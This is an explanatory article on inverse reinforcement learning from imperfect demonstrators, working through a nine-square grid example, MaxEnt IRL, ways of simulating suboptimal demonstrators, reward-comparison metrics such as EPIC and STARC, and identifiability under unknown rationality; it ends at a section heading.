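# Learning reward functions from noisy or suboptimal demonstrators

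## Inferring a reward from behaviour that is not optimal

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function that would explain the observed behaviour of a demonstrator, which may be a person or a program. A reward function assigns a number to each thing that can happen. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the reward function and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. Ng and Russell formalised IRL in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal. Real demonstrators make mistakes, lack practice and hold false beliefs, and a learner that assumes every action is the best one available will misinterpret those faults as preferences.

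This matters most when the aim is to find out what people want. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues argue in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that an autonomous system needs to align its values with those of the people around it to help them without posing unwarranted risks. Inferring those values from behaviour requires a model of how values lead to behaviour, and Skalse and Abate stress in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that for humans the true relationship is very complex.

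Copying a demonstrator's behaviour repeats the demonstrator's mistakes and gives little guidance once the surroundings change. With a correct reward, a planner can work out what to do even in a place where nobody has demonstrated anything.

### A world of nine squares

A three-by-three grid is enough to introduce the vocabulary. A walker starts in the bottom-left square and moves up, down, left or right; a move into the outer wall leaves the walker in place. The walk ends when the walker reaches home, for a reward of 10, or the kiosk, for a reward of 2. Each step into the mud gives a reward of −4, and all other moves give 0.

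| Kiosk: +2, ends | empty | Home: +10, ends |
|---|---|---|
| empty | Mud: −4 | empty |
| Start | empty | empty |

This is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states (the squares), a set of actions (the moves), a rule giving the probability of each next state, a starting state, a reward function r and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. The return of a walk is the sum of its discounted rewards, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ to the power t.

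With γ = 0.9, the best route is right, right, up, up, which collects 10 on the fourth move for a return of 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. An equally short route through the mud returns 3.69, and a walk to the kiosk returns 1.8. A policy's suboptimality is the gap between its expected return and the best available, so the muddy route is suboptimal by 3.6.

The action value Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. In the bottom-middle square, moving right has a value of 8.1. Bumping into the bottom wall wastes a step and has a value of 7.29. Going back left has a value of 6.56, and stepping up into the mud has a value of 4.1.

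The occupancy measure, which is used throughout the field, is the discounted share of time that a policy spends on each state-action pair. For the best route, the shares are 10%, 9%, 8.1% and 7.3% for the four moves and 65.6% for the time after the walk has ended. Multiplying each share by the reward for that pair, adding the results and dividing by 1 − γ gives the return. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same return under every possible reward.

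In the inverse problem, the learner sees the grid, the rules of movement and a set of recorded walks, but not the rewards of 10, 2 and −4. It has to infer from the walks what the walker was trying to achieve.

### Why even perfect behaviour leaves the reward ambiguous

Even if the walker never errs, the learner cannot determine the reward. A reward of zero everywhere makes every walk optimal, and so does any constant reward received at every step forever. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy and proposed choosing, among the rewards that fit, one that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from other policies.

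Adding a constant to the reward can change the best policy when an episode can end early. If the walker receives a reward of 1 for every step until the walk ends and nothing afterwards, the best policy is to stay in a corner to prolong the walk. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same effect in Hopper, a simulated robot task that stops when the robot falls. There, a fixed positive reward per step until termination is enough to produce behaviour that looks competent. A learner can do well on such a task having learned almost nothing from the demonstrator, so they recommend episodes of fixed length for comparing algorithms.

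Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also leaves the optimal policy alone. A less obvious change is potential shaping. Assign any number Φ(s) to each state, and add to the reward for moving from s to s′ the term

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along a walk, the potential of each square after the first is counted once on arrival and once on departure, with opposite signs and matching discounts, so the two additions cancel. Only the potential of the starting square remains (taking the potential to be zero once the walk has ended). Every walk from that square therefore gains or loses the same amount, and their ranking does not change. Ng, Harada and Russell, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), proved that shaping preserves the optimal policy, and that any change other than shaping and positive rescaling may alter it unless one assumes more about the environment.

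The shaped reward can look very different from the original. Suppose Φ of each square is the best return available from there. In the bottom-middle square, moving right then gives a reward of 0, bumping the wall −0.81, going left −1.54 and stepping into the mud −4. Arriving home gives no reward. A perfect walker behaves the same way under both functions, even though the original rewards reaching home and the shaped one penalizes errors along the way.

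That ambiguity does little damage, since either function leads a planner to the same policy. Other differences do harm and, as Gleave and Toyer note, may show up only in states that no demonstration visits. For example, suppose the top-middle square holds a pit with a reward of −100. The best route never goes near it, so the recorded walks fit a world with the pit as well as one without. If the middle square of the right-hand column is then blocked, the only way home leads through the mud and then the top-middle square. That is still the best plan without the pit, but with it, the walker should settle for the kiosk. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) start from this difficulty in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement*. The rewards that fit the old behaviour, called the feasible set, can lead to different policies in the new setting, so choosing between them requires something beyond the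 data.

### Three ways of falling short

All of this assumed a faultless walker. "Suboptimal" covers at least three different failings, and the literature often runs them together.

Random error is a departure from the intended action, drawn independently at each step. For example, a walker who means to go right occasionally slips and moves in another direction. Over a thousand walks, the slips scatter, going right remains the most common move, and more data brings the learner closer to the underlying pattern.

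Low skill or missing knowledge is a different cause of suboptimal behaviour. A walker who has never explored the bottom-right corner may walk through the mud every time, losing 3.6 on each trip. This walker dislikes mud as much as anyone but has not found the way round it, which practice would fix. The natural measure of this kind of suboptimality is how far the demonstrator falls short of the best return, and this varies from one demonstrator to the next.

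Systematic errors recur in the same situations however much the demonstrator practises. For example, a short-sighted walker might plan with a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.9. From the start, home is four moves away and looks worth 0.27, while the kiosk is two moves away and looks worth 0.6, so the walker always goes to the kiosk. A learner that assumes optimal planning with γ = 0.9 must conclude that the kiosk is worth at least 81% as much as home, when the true figure is 20%. Observing more walks would not correct this error, because they would all provide the same evidence.

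The three failings are hard to separate. A walker who has never seen the corner and one who wrongly believes it is flooded produce identical records, and a half-trained program usually shows all three failings at once. The distinction still determines what a learner can achieve, because the standard method models only random error.

### How maximum entropy IRL works

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues introduced maximum entropy IRL (MaxEnt IRL) in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008) because recorded behaviour is noisy and imperfect. Earlier methods looked for a reward that made the demonstrations both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives, but such a reward may not exist when the demonstrator is imperfect.

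MaxEnt IRL gives every action some probability. The Boltzmann choice rule says how much:

π(a | s) = exp(β·Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(s, b)), summing over all actions b.

The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the demonstrator favours better actions. At β = 0, the walker in the bottom-middle square picks each of the four moves a quarter of the time. At β = 1, with the action values given above, it goes right about 60% of the time, bumps into the wall 27%, turns back 13% and steps into the mud 1%. At β = 5 it goes right 98% of the time, and this share approaches 100% as β grows without limit. At any finite β above 0, the walker makes worse mistakes less often.

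Those percentages used action values that assume no mistakes after the current move, which is an odd assumption for a demonstrator who will keep making them. Ziebart and colleagues show that this choice affects the probabilities of whole routes. Suppose there are three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first move. The Boltzmann rule over optimal action values gives each of the two possible first moves a probability of 50%, so the routes that share a move get 25% each and the third gets 50%, although it is no better.

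MaxEnt IRL avoids this by replacing the ordinary action value with a "soft" one. Three equations, the soft Bellman equations and the policy they imply, define it:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ·E[V(s′)]

V(s) = (1/β)·log Σ exp(β·Q(s, a)), summing over all actions a

π(a | s) = exp(β·(Q(s, a) − V(s)))

The first line defines an action's value in the usual way, as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the action leads. The second replaces the value of the best action with a smooth version of the maximum. This slightly exceeds the true maximum, and by more when several actions are nearly as good, so a state with many decent options scores higher than a state with one. If β = 1, there is no discounting, and each of the three routes is worth R, then the fork where two of them separate is worth R + log 2. The first move those two share is therefore twice as likely as the other, and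 each route is taken with probability one third. A planner solves the equations by applying them repeatedly from an initial guess, which always converges to a single answer when γ is below 1.

Gleave and Toyer fix β at 1, while *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses the same equations with a temperature λ, which is 1/β. Only the product of β and the reward affects the choices, so doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. Potential shaping still leaves the choices unchanged.

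What remains is to fit the reward. In the basic version it is a weighted sum of features, r(s, a) = θ·f(s, a). For the grid, three features will do: entering home, entering the kiosk, entering the mud. The learner seeks the weights θ that make the recorded actions most probable. Taking logarithms of the policy and adding up along the walks, with later steps discounted, most terms cancel and leave

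L(θ) = β·(average return of the demonstrations under θ − V(start)) + a constant.

So a good θ scores the observed walks highly compared with everything else the walker could have done. Differentiating gives the result that makes the method practical:

gradient of L = β·(demonstrator's feature counts − model's feature counts),

where a feature count is the expected discounted number of times the feature occurs.

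Before the first step on the grid, all weights are zero, so the model moves at random. Its discounted counts are 0.13 for home, 0.28 for the kiosk and 0.64 for the mud, while a perfect demonstrator's are 0.73, 0 and 0. The differences are +0.60, −0.28 and −0.64, so the weight on home rises and the other two fall. The learner then solves the soft Bellman equations again with the new weights, recomputes the model's counts and takes another step, repeating this until the two sets of counts agree.

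The model's behaviour never exactly matches that of this flawless demonstrator, because any finite weights leave the model some chance of a mistake. The weight on home therefore keeps growing, and the weight on the kiosk, whose true reward is 2, drifts below zero because the demonstrator never goes there. If the demonstrator instead makes occasional mistakes, and makes fewer of them where they would lose more reward, the weights can settle at finite values. The theory of identification covers how much can be learned about the reward from such mistakes.

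If the true reward is a weighted sum of the same features, a policy that matches the demonstrator's feature counts earns exactly the same reward as the demonstrator, whatever the true weights are. A policy fitted to a poor demonstrator therefore does equally poorly. Whether the inferred weights are right depends on whether the demonstrator's choices followed the Boltzmann model.

The name comes from a second way to derive the same algorithm. Many policies match a given set of feature counts, and choosing the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most random, gives the soft policy above. The principle remains in use, for instance in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026). Recent versions use causal entropy, which conditions each action only on what the demonstrator could have known at the time. The 2008 formula weighed whole paths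 by their reward, which is exact when moves have certain outcomes but misleading otherwise. Gleave and Toyer give the example of a shortcut that leads to a reward of 1 half the time and −100 the other half, and a slower path that always leads to the 1. The path formula treats the lucky outcome as something the agent can secure for a small fixed penalty, so it can predict that a sensible agent takes the gamble.

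Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. On 7,403 held-out trips, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the one the driver took, compared with 77.3% for the Boltzmann rule over optimal action values and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. These are modest gains in prediction. The drivers' true reward was unknown, so nobody could check the learned costs of a left turn or a mile of local road against it.

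## How artificial demonstrators are made and how a recovered reward is scored

Researchers cannot directly observe a human demonstrator's true reward, so they build synthetic demonstrators whose reward they know. They write down a true reward, solve for a good policy, degrade that policy in a controlled way, and record trajectories from it. They then give the trajectories to a learner and compare the reward it recovers with the original. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives two reasons for using simulation. First, people show a mixture of irrationalities, so an experimenter cannot choose which one a human subject has. Second, any attempt to measure a person's true reward depends on assumptions about how that person errs.

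In the bachelor's thesis *Investigating the Extent to which Inverse Reinforcement Learning can Learn Rewards*, Perdikis (2023) ran the procedure on a five-by-five grid with the start and goal in opposite corners. For each kind of error, Perdikis generated 200 walks and ran MaxEnt IRL on them, then repeated the process 100 times because a single batch of random errors could be unrepresentative.

### Recipes for an imperfect demonstrator

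Researchers most often simulate demonstrators with the Boltzmann rule, or softmax over action values, using a lower β for a worse demonstrator. The rule models noisy judgement.

A cruder recipe substitutes a random action with probability p at every step:

π_p(a | s) = (1 − p)·π*(a | s) + p / (number of actions),

where π* is the optimal policy. Perdikis uses it to stand for outside disturbances, system failures and human slips. The random draw sometimes lands on the best action anyway, so with four actions and one best choice the demonstrator errs on three quarters of p of its steps. These slips take no account of cost. In the bottom-middle square of the nine-square grid, a walker with p = 0.53 goes right 60% of the time, just like a Boltzmann walker with β = 1. But the slipping walker steps into the mud 13% of the time, compared with 1% for the Boltzmann walker.

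The same p can also mean very different levels of skill. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, mixed random actions into the behaviour of trained agents in five Atari games and five simulated robot tasks. As the share of random actions η rose, the return followed an S-shaped curve,

return(η) = c / (1 + exp(−k(η − x₀))) + y₀,

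which fitted the measurements with an average R² of 0.996. The four constants differed between tasks and agents. Ten per cent noise may be harmless in one game and ruinous in another, so a study should report the demonstrator's return as well as its noise level.

To simulate recurring errors, Perdikis altered the policy before recording any walks. Each action in each state had a probability p of having its share reset to one quarter, and the shares in that state were then rescaled to add up to 1. All 200 walks came from the same altered policy. This represents imprecise control, faulty sensing or a bias that all the demonstrators share. The systematic error is mild, though, because a wrong action can tie with the best one but never overtake it. If the original policy always goes right, for example, resetting only "up" gives right 80% and up 20%, and resetting both gives 50% each. The short-sighted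 walker of the earlier example, by contrast, goes to the kiosk every time.

Another method leaves most of the walks perfect and corrupts a fraction q of them. In each corrupted walk, Perdikis gave every step a 50% chance of being a random wrong action. This simulates an unfiltered data set in which a few contributors err badly or approach the task differently. Corrupted walks tend to be longer, so they can make up more than a fraction q of the recorded steps.

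A more natural way to simulate low skill is to stop training an agent early and record its behavior. A researcher can save the policy at several points in training and rank the saved versions by their true return. Their mistakes look more like a learner's than random errors do, but the researcher has less control over them. Two half-trained agents with equal returns may fail in quite different ways, one by wandering and the other by repeating the same mistake.

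Chan and colleagues instead change how the demonstrator plans. An ordinary planner repeats the Bellman update,

V(s) ← max over actions of Σ P(s′)·(r + γV(s′)),

where P(s′) is the probability that the action leads to s′ and the sum runs over all possible next states. Changing one part of this update produces a demonstrator with a particular bias.

| Recipe | Change to the update | Failing it stands for |
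|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | the maximum becomes an average weighted by exp(β·value) | noisy decisions |
| Illusion of control | P becomes Pⁿ, rescaled to add up to 1 | overrating one's control over chance |
| Optimism or pessimism | P is multiplied by exp(ω(r + γV(s′))) and rescaled | expecting good or bad outcomes too often |
| Prospect | a gain r becomes log(1 + r); a loss of size x becomes −c·log(1 + x) | loss aversion, insensitivity to scale |
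| Extremal | r + γV(s′) becomes the larger of r and (1 − α)r + αV(s′) | caring only about the peak of an experience |
| Myopic discount | γ is lower | undervaluing the future |
| Myopic value iteration | the planner stops after h updates | looking only h steps ahead |
| Hyperbolic | r + γV(s′) becomes (r + V(s′)) / (1 + kV(s′)) | discounting the near future steeply and the far future gently |

The walker who planned with γ = 0.3 is an example of the myopic discount. Under the illusion of control with n = 2, the demonstrator plans as if a move that succeeds 80% of the time succeeded 94% of the time. Most of these recipes produce systematic errors, because the planner prefers the same wrong action on every visit to a state.

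To simulate a demonstrator with missing knowledge, the researcher solves for a policy under the transitions that the demonstrator believes in, then records walks under the true ones. Removing the bottom-right corner from the demonstrator's map reproduces the earlier walker who never found the way round the mud. The illusion of control is the closest recipe in the table, but it has no effect in a grid where every move has a certain outcome, because raising a probability of 0 or 1 to a power leaves it unchanged.

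### Two Boltzmann recipes that give different data

Papers use "Boltzmann" for more than one kind of policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) defines the Boltzmann-rational policy as a softmax over ordinary optimal values. MaxEnt IRL assumes the soft-optimal policy, whose values come from the soft Bellman equations. Skalse and Abate treat the two as separate models of behaviour.

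A small example shows how far apart they can be. Action a ends the episode with a reward of 1. Action b gives 0 and leads to a state with three actions, each of which ends the episode with a reward of 1. Set β = 1 and leave out discounting. Both a and b have an ordinary optimal value of 1, so the softmax picks each half the time. In the soft equations, the state after b has a value of

log(e + e + e) = 1 + ln 3 ≈ 2.10.

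The soft value of b is therefore ln 3 higher than that of a. Since e^(ln 3) = 3, the soft-optimal policy picks b three times as often as a, or three times in four.

Suppose a MaxEnt learner receives the 50/50 data. It can explain equal choices only if a and b have equal soft values. If the three endings after b keep their reward of 1, the reward for a must be 2.10. The learner has overvalued a's path by ln 3, about 1.10, although the demonstrator was not biased towards a, and more data would not correct the error. If the true reward for a were 0.5, the learner would infer 1.60, and a planner using that reward would choose a and get only half the reward available.

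The Boltzmann recipe in Chan and colleagues' table is a third variant, which passes a weighted average back to earlier states. In the example above, it gives the same result as the ordinary softmax because the three endings have equal values, so their average is that same value. If the endings were instead worth 1, 0 and 0, the state after b would be worth 1 under optimal values, 1.55 under soft values and 0.58 under the weighted average. With the same β and true reward, the demonstrator would then choose b 50%, 63% or 40% of the time, respectively.

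When researchers use existing data, they may not know how the demonstrator chose its actions. In *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive their method by assuming a soft-optimal demonstrator. Their main experiments use existing recordings of a point moving through mazes, a robot arm in a kitchen, a robot hand turning a pen and a tool pushing a T-shaped block. They note that they cannot verify how the demonstrators in the manipulation data chose their actions. They chose the demonstrators themselves only in a side experiment on three simulated walking and swimming tasks, where they sampled actions from agents trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that rewards randomness as well as return.

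### Comparing the numbers directly

The simplest way to score a recovered reward is to add up how far it is from the true reward on each square. But in the nine-square grid, multiplying every reward by ten leaves all the best routes unchanged and moves the rewards for home, kiosk and mud a total of 144 away from their true values. A reward of zero everywhere is only 16 away, and a reward that reverses every preference is within a fraction of a point of 16 if its values are small enough.

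Perdikis compared the reward that MaxEnt IRL recovered from walks with errors against the one it recovered from perfect walks, summing the absolute differences over all 25 squares and also averaging them as percentages. This measures how much the errors changed the recovered reward, but a small difference would not reveal whether the reward recovered from perfect walks was itself wrong. A square with a recovered reward near zero can also dominate the percentage average.

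In Chan and colleagues' small random worlds, the true reward is one of 64 candidates, and an exact Bayesian calculation gives the probability of each candidate after the demonstrations. They score the result by log loss, which is −log of the probability given to the true candidate, rather than by a distance between rewards. Equal belief in all 64 candidates scores 4.16, and certainty about the true one scores 0. Because the calculation is exact, the score measures how informative the behaviour is, separately from the quality of the learning algorithm. The method works only when the researcher can list the candidates, and it penalises belief in a harmless near-copy of the true reward as much as belief in its opposite.

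Correlation does not depend on the rewards' scale. A researcher can correlate two rewards over individual moves, or correlate their totals over whole trajectories, called returns. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the values follow a straight line, and Spearman's compares their rankings. Potential shaping can change either correlation. The original reward and the shaped one described earlier have a Pearson correlation of only 0.34 over the 28 moves available in the nine-square grid before the walk ends.

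Comparing whole-episode returns fixes this if every episode starts in the same state, but when starting states vary, shaping adds different amounts to different returns. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) compared episode returns for two equivalent rewards for a point moving along a line and found a distance of 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Distances that ignore shaping and scale

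Gleave and colleagues proposed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) to remove shaping before comparing anything. It replaces each reward R(s, a, s′) with

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where S, A and S′ are states and actions drawn at random and E is the average over the draws. In words, it subtracts the average reward for leaving s, adds the discounted average reward for leaving s′ and removes a constant. Raising the potential of s lowers both R(s, a, s′) and the average reward for leaving s by the same amount, so the subtraction cancels it. The same happens at s′ with the signs reversed. EPIC then correlates the two adjusted rewards over a sample of moves and reports

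distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2),

where ρ is the Pearson correlation. This gives 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites. The two grid rewards that correlated at 0.34 have an EPIC distance of 0.

Gleave and colleagues also proved that a small distance limits the harm. If A is the true reward and a planner optimises B, the loss of return is at most

16K·‖A‖·distance / (1 − γ),

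where ‖A‖ is the size of the true reward and K grows when the sample under-represents moves that the optimal policies for A and B make. The guarantee is worthless if the sample omits those moves altogether.

*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) lists scale, shift and shaping as the changes that EPIC ignores. A shift can still change the best policy when episodes end early, as the earlier example of a constant reward showed. Adding 1.5 to every reward in the nine-square grid leaves the EPIC distance at 0. But because the walker collects the extra 1.5 only until the walk ends, it earns 15 by staying in a corner forever and 12.4 by going home.

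Another problem is that the random draws in the formula include moves that cannot happen, such as a jump across the grid. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward can be inaccurate on moves outside its training data. It proposes the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which uses the environment's transition probabilities in the adjustment.

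Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, went further with a family of distances called Standardised Reward Comparison. Suppose a step onto ice leads to either of two squares with equal probability. A reward of 1 in both squares has the same average as 2 in one and 0 in the other, so the change cannot affect which policy is better, yet EPIC can assign the pair a positive distance. A STARC distance removes this difference along with shaping. One version picks any fixed policy, computes its value V in each state under the reward R, and uses

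c(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

averaging over where the action really leads. It then divides the result by its overall size and measures the distance between the two standardised rewards.

A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. It also gives upper and lower bounds on the worst possible loss, relative to the gap between the best and worst returns available. EPIC's bound instead depends on the size of the reward, which can be very large even when all policies get nearly the same return. In random worlds with 32 states, Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards and correlated each distance with the loss from optimising the wrong reward. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the comparable STARC distance.

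On the scale in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), 0 means that two rewards rank policies in the same order, 1 means the opposite order, and 0.5 means no relation. Almost all pairs of rewards lie close to 0.5, so a score of 0.45 is poor. Estimates from samples can be far off. In a simulated reaching task, on a scale that ran to 2, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between two rewards whose true distance was 0. They still got the expected ranking, with a random reward at 1.38 and the exact opposite of the true reward at 1.71.

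### Training a new policy on the recovered reward

The traditional test is to train a policy on the recovered reward and measure its return under the true one. This shows directly whether the recovered reward produces good behavior, but it takes a lot of compute, and a correct reward can score badly because the training algorithm failed. A wrong reward can also score well. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a learner that infers the order A, C, B. The agent goes to A in either case, so the mistake appears only when A is out of reach.

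Retraining in a changed environment can expose such mistakes. In one of Gleave and colleagues' grids, the rewards Path and Cliff have the same optimal policy when moves are certain, but different ones when the agent may slip towards a penalised drop. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27. Retraining tests only the change that the researcher thought of, and it requires training a policy in the changed environment.

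Gleave and colleagues compared these scores in PointMaze, where a simulated point must get round a wall to a goal. They learned one reward from preferences between pairs of trajectories and another with adversarial IRL (AIRL), which trains a policy to imitate the demonstrations while training a reward to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the demonstrations. They also designed a deceptive reward called Mirage, which matches the true reward everywhere except near one distant spot behind the wall, where its value is higher than at the goal. Returns closer to zero are better.

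| Reward | EPIC distance on near-optimal runs | EPIC distance on mixed runs | Return after retraining | Return with the wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00005 | 0.00004 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| From preferences | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

On near-optimal runs, Mirage's distance from the true reward is the same as the true reward's distance from itself, because those runs never approach the spot where the two rewards differ. Yet a policy trained on Mirage gets a return of −30.4. Mixing in random runs raises the distance to 0.397, because some of them reach that spot. Scoring a reward only on good behaviour could therefore miss this kind of fault completely.

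AIRL fails differently. The policy trained alongside its reward returned −5.05, about as good as training on the true reward, but a new policy trained from scratch on the finished reward returned −30.7. A researcher who tested only the first policy would have concluded that AIRL had recovered the reward, when it had mainly produced a good imitator. The last column also shows how noisy retraining can be. With the wall moved, training on the preference-based reward gave a higher return than training on the true reward, although a learned reward cannot be more accurate than the true one.

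Simpler behavioural checks are easier to pass. Perdikis checked whether a policy planned on the recovered reward reached the goal within 25,000 steps, and compared its path length with that of the policy planned on the reward from perfect walks. On the nine-square grid, a reward that values mud at +0.1 instead of −4 would pass both checks. The walker still gets home in four moves but goes through the mud, so its true return is 3.69 instead of 7.29.

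### Telling good trajectories from bad

Retraining is hard in complicated tasks, so some researchers only check whether the recovered reward scores good trajectories higher than bad ones. The difficulty of this test depends on the bad examples. If every good walk in the grid goes home and every bad one goes to the kiosk, a reward that gives 1 for reaching home and ignores everything else classifies them perfectly, even though it contains no information about mud.

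Chen, Zhang and colleagues scored recovered rewards in several ways. For the mazes and the kitchen, they trained a new SAC policy on each recovered reward and counted successes or completed subtasks in the original environment. For the pen and the T-shaped block, they measured how accurately each reward separated equal numbers of high-quality and low-quality trajectories. On all six tasks, they also computed Pearson and Spearman correlations with the true reward over the same state-action pairs. They did not test the rewards in a changed environment. Harmless shaping also lowers correlations computed over individual moves.

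The scores are not always consistent. On the block-pushing task, a competing method, Offline ML-IRL, recovered a reward that had a Pearson correlation of 0.45 with the true reward but classified only 42.7% of the trajectories correctly, which is worse than chance. The proposed method's rewards had nearly the same correlation in the smallest maze (0.83) and the largest (0.84). At the method's default settings, however, policies trained on those rewards succeeded 98% of the time in the smallest maze and 31% in the largest. The larger maze may be harder for SAC to learn, or small errors in the reward may reduce success more over a long route. Separating the two explanations would require SAC's success rate in the largest maze when trained on the true reward.

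## Theory: what random choices reveal when their randomness is understood

In the bottom-middle square of the nine-square grid, a perfect walker always goes right. This shows that going right is best but not by how much, because the walker would do the same if the penalty for stepping in the mud were 0.1 or 400 instead of 4. A Boltzmann walker with β = 1 steps into the mud on about 1% of visits to that square. If the penalty were only 0.1, the figure would be 35%, so a learner given β can work out the penalty from how often the walker steps in the mud.

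Chan and colleagues prove an extreme version of this. They describe problems with one state, two actions and any number of candidate reward functions, in which perfect choices carry no information about which candidate is true and Boltzmann choices identify it exactly. For example, suppose the first action always gives a reward of 0 and the second gives a fixed reward that could be any whole number from 1 to 1,000. A perfect chooser always takes the second action, while a Boltzmann chooser takes the first with a probability that differs for each candidate. However, the proof assumes the learner knows the chooser's exact probabilities, and no realistic record of choices would be long enough to distinguish a reward of 999 from one of 1,000.

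Errors help in this way only if their frequency depends on how much they reduce reward. The slipping walker described earlier slips at the same rate however bad the result, so its steps into the mud provide no information about how bad the mud is.

### From choice frequencies to rewards

The soft-optimal policy chooses action a with probability exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))). Taking logarithms gives

log π(a | s) = β(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

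V(s) is the same for every action in a state, so it disappears when the learner compares two of them:

log(π(a | s) / π(b | s)) = β(Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)).

The same subtraction works for a softmax over ordinary action values, such as the one the walker uses with β = 1. In the bottom-middle square, the walker goes right 59.6% of the time and bumps into the wall 26.5% of the time. The logarithm of the ratio of these two percentages is 0.81, which is the difference between the two action values, 8.1 and 7.29.

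An action value combines the immediate reward with everything that follows, and the learner wants the immediate reward alone. Substituting Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] into the first equation and rearranging gives

r(s, a) = (1/β)·log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

With unlimited data the learner knows the first term and where each action leads, but V remains unknown. *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that the observed policy does not restrict V. Whatever number we assign to each state, the formula gives a reward that makes the observed policy soft-optimal, with those numbers as its soft values. The proof bounds the difference between the assigned numbers and the reward's actual soft values. By the soft Bellman equation, the largest difference is at most γ times itself and the smallest is at least γ times itself. Since γ is below 1,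 both must be zero.

The compatible rewards therefore have one free value per state. With n states and k actions there are nk unknown rewards, but the choice probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers. In the nine-square grid, the walker can make 28 moves from the seven squares where the walk continues. The frequencies of these moves give 21 independent numbers, which leaves seven values free.

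This freedom is the potential shaping introduced earlier. Raising the chosen value of a state by some amount has the same effect on the reward as lowering its potential by that amount. Skalse and Abate prove that the softmax over ordinary values leaves the same ambiguity as the soft-optimal policy. Under both rules, we also can't tell from the choices how an action's reward is divided among its possible next states, as in the earlier example of a step onto ice.

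A perfect demonstrator narrows down the reward function far less than one whose randomness is understood, because its choices show only that the chosen action is worth at least as much as the alternatives. For example, in a task that never ends, any fixed policy is optimal under a reward of 1 for whatever the demonstrator does and 0 for everything else.

### An unknown β hides the scale of the reward

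Every formula above assumes β is known. Only the product of β and the reward affects the choices, so a learner that does not know β cannot determine the scale of the reward. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) makes this point about competing players whose rationality is unknown, and adds that assuming the wrong β biases the scale of the recovered rewards.

A learner that assumes β = 1 recovers β times the true reward, apart from shaping. If the walker in the grid has a β of 0.5, the learner estimates the rewards as 5 for home, 1 for the kiosk and −2 for the mud. Observing more walks reduces the uncertainty in these estimates but does not correct them.

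This does no harm if a planner only maximises the recovered reward, but it matters when someone compares or combines the rewards of different people. Suppose two walkers have the same reward, but one has a β of 0.5 and the other, who is steadier, has a β of 2. A learner that assumes β = 1 for both infers that the steadier walker minds the mud four times as much. If it then adds the two rewards to plan a route for both, it gives the steadier walker's wishes four times the weight.

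Theorists usually avoid the problem by assuming they know β. Cao and colleagues do this, as does *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which also adds a penalty to the likelihood to help select one of the many rewards that fit.

Zhu, Fang and Zheng (2026), in *TRAIL-IRL*, instead fix the scale by convention, centring every reward and rescaling it to a standard size. They consider unlabelled trajectories from individuals who may differ both in what they want and in how consistently they pursue it. Their model has K possible rewards and H possible temperatures, where a temperature is 1/β, and each trajectory comes from one of the K × H combinations. With the scale fixed and under stated conditions, the distribution of sufficiently long trajectories determines the rewards, the temperatures, how common each combination is, and the values of K and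 H.

They also prove that, under the same conditions, a mixture of K × H rewards with a single shared temperature cannot reproduce such data. This result depends on the rescaling, because if rewards could take any size, the simpler model could reproduce a steadier individual's choices by using a larger reward. The rescaling also makes a high temperature ambiguous, since weak preferences can produce the same choices as strong preferences combined with poor judgement.

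Zhu and colleagues applied the model to 140 yearly migration records from 79 white storks. A standard criterion that penalises extra parameters favoured four rewards and three temperatures. Younger birds were more likely to belong to a group that migrated south-west, and older birds to one that stayed in the north. The storks' true rewards are unknown, so the evidence that the method recovers rewards comes from simulations. There, it did better than shared-temperature mixtures with the same number of components.

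### Two discount factors or two environments

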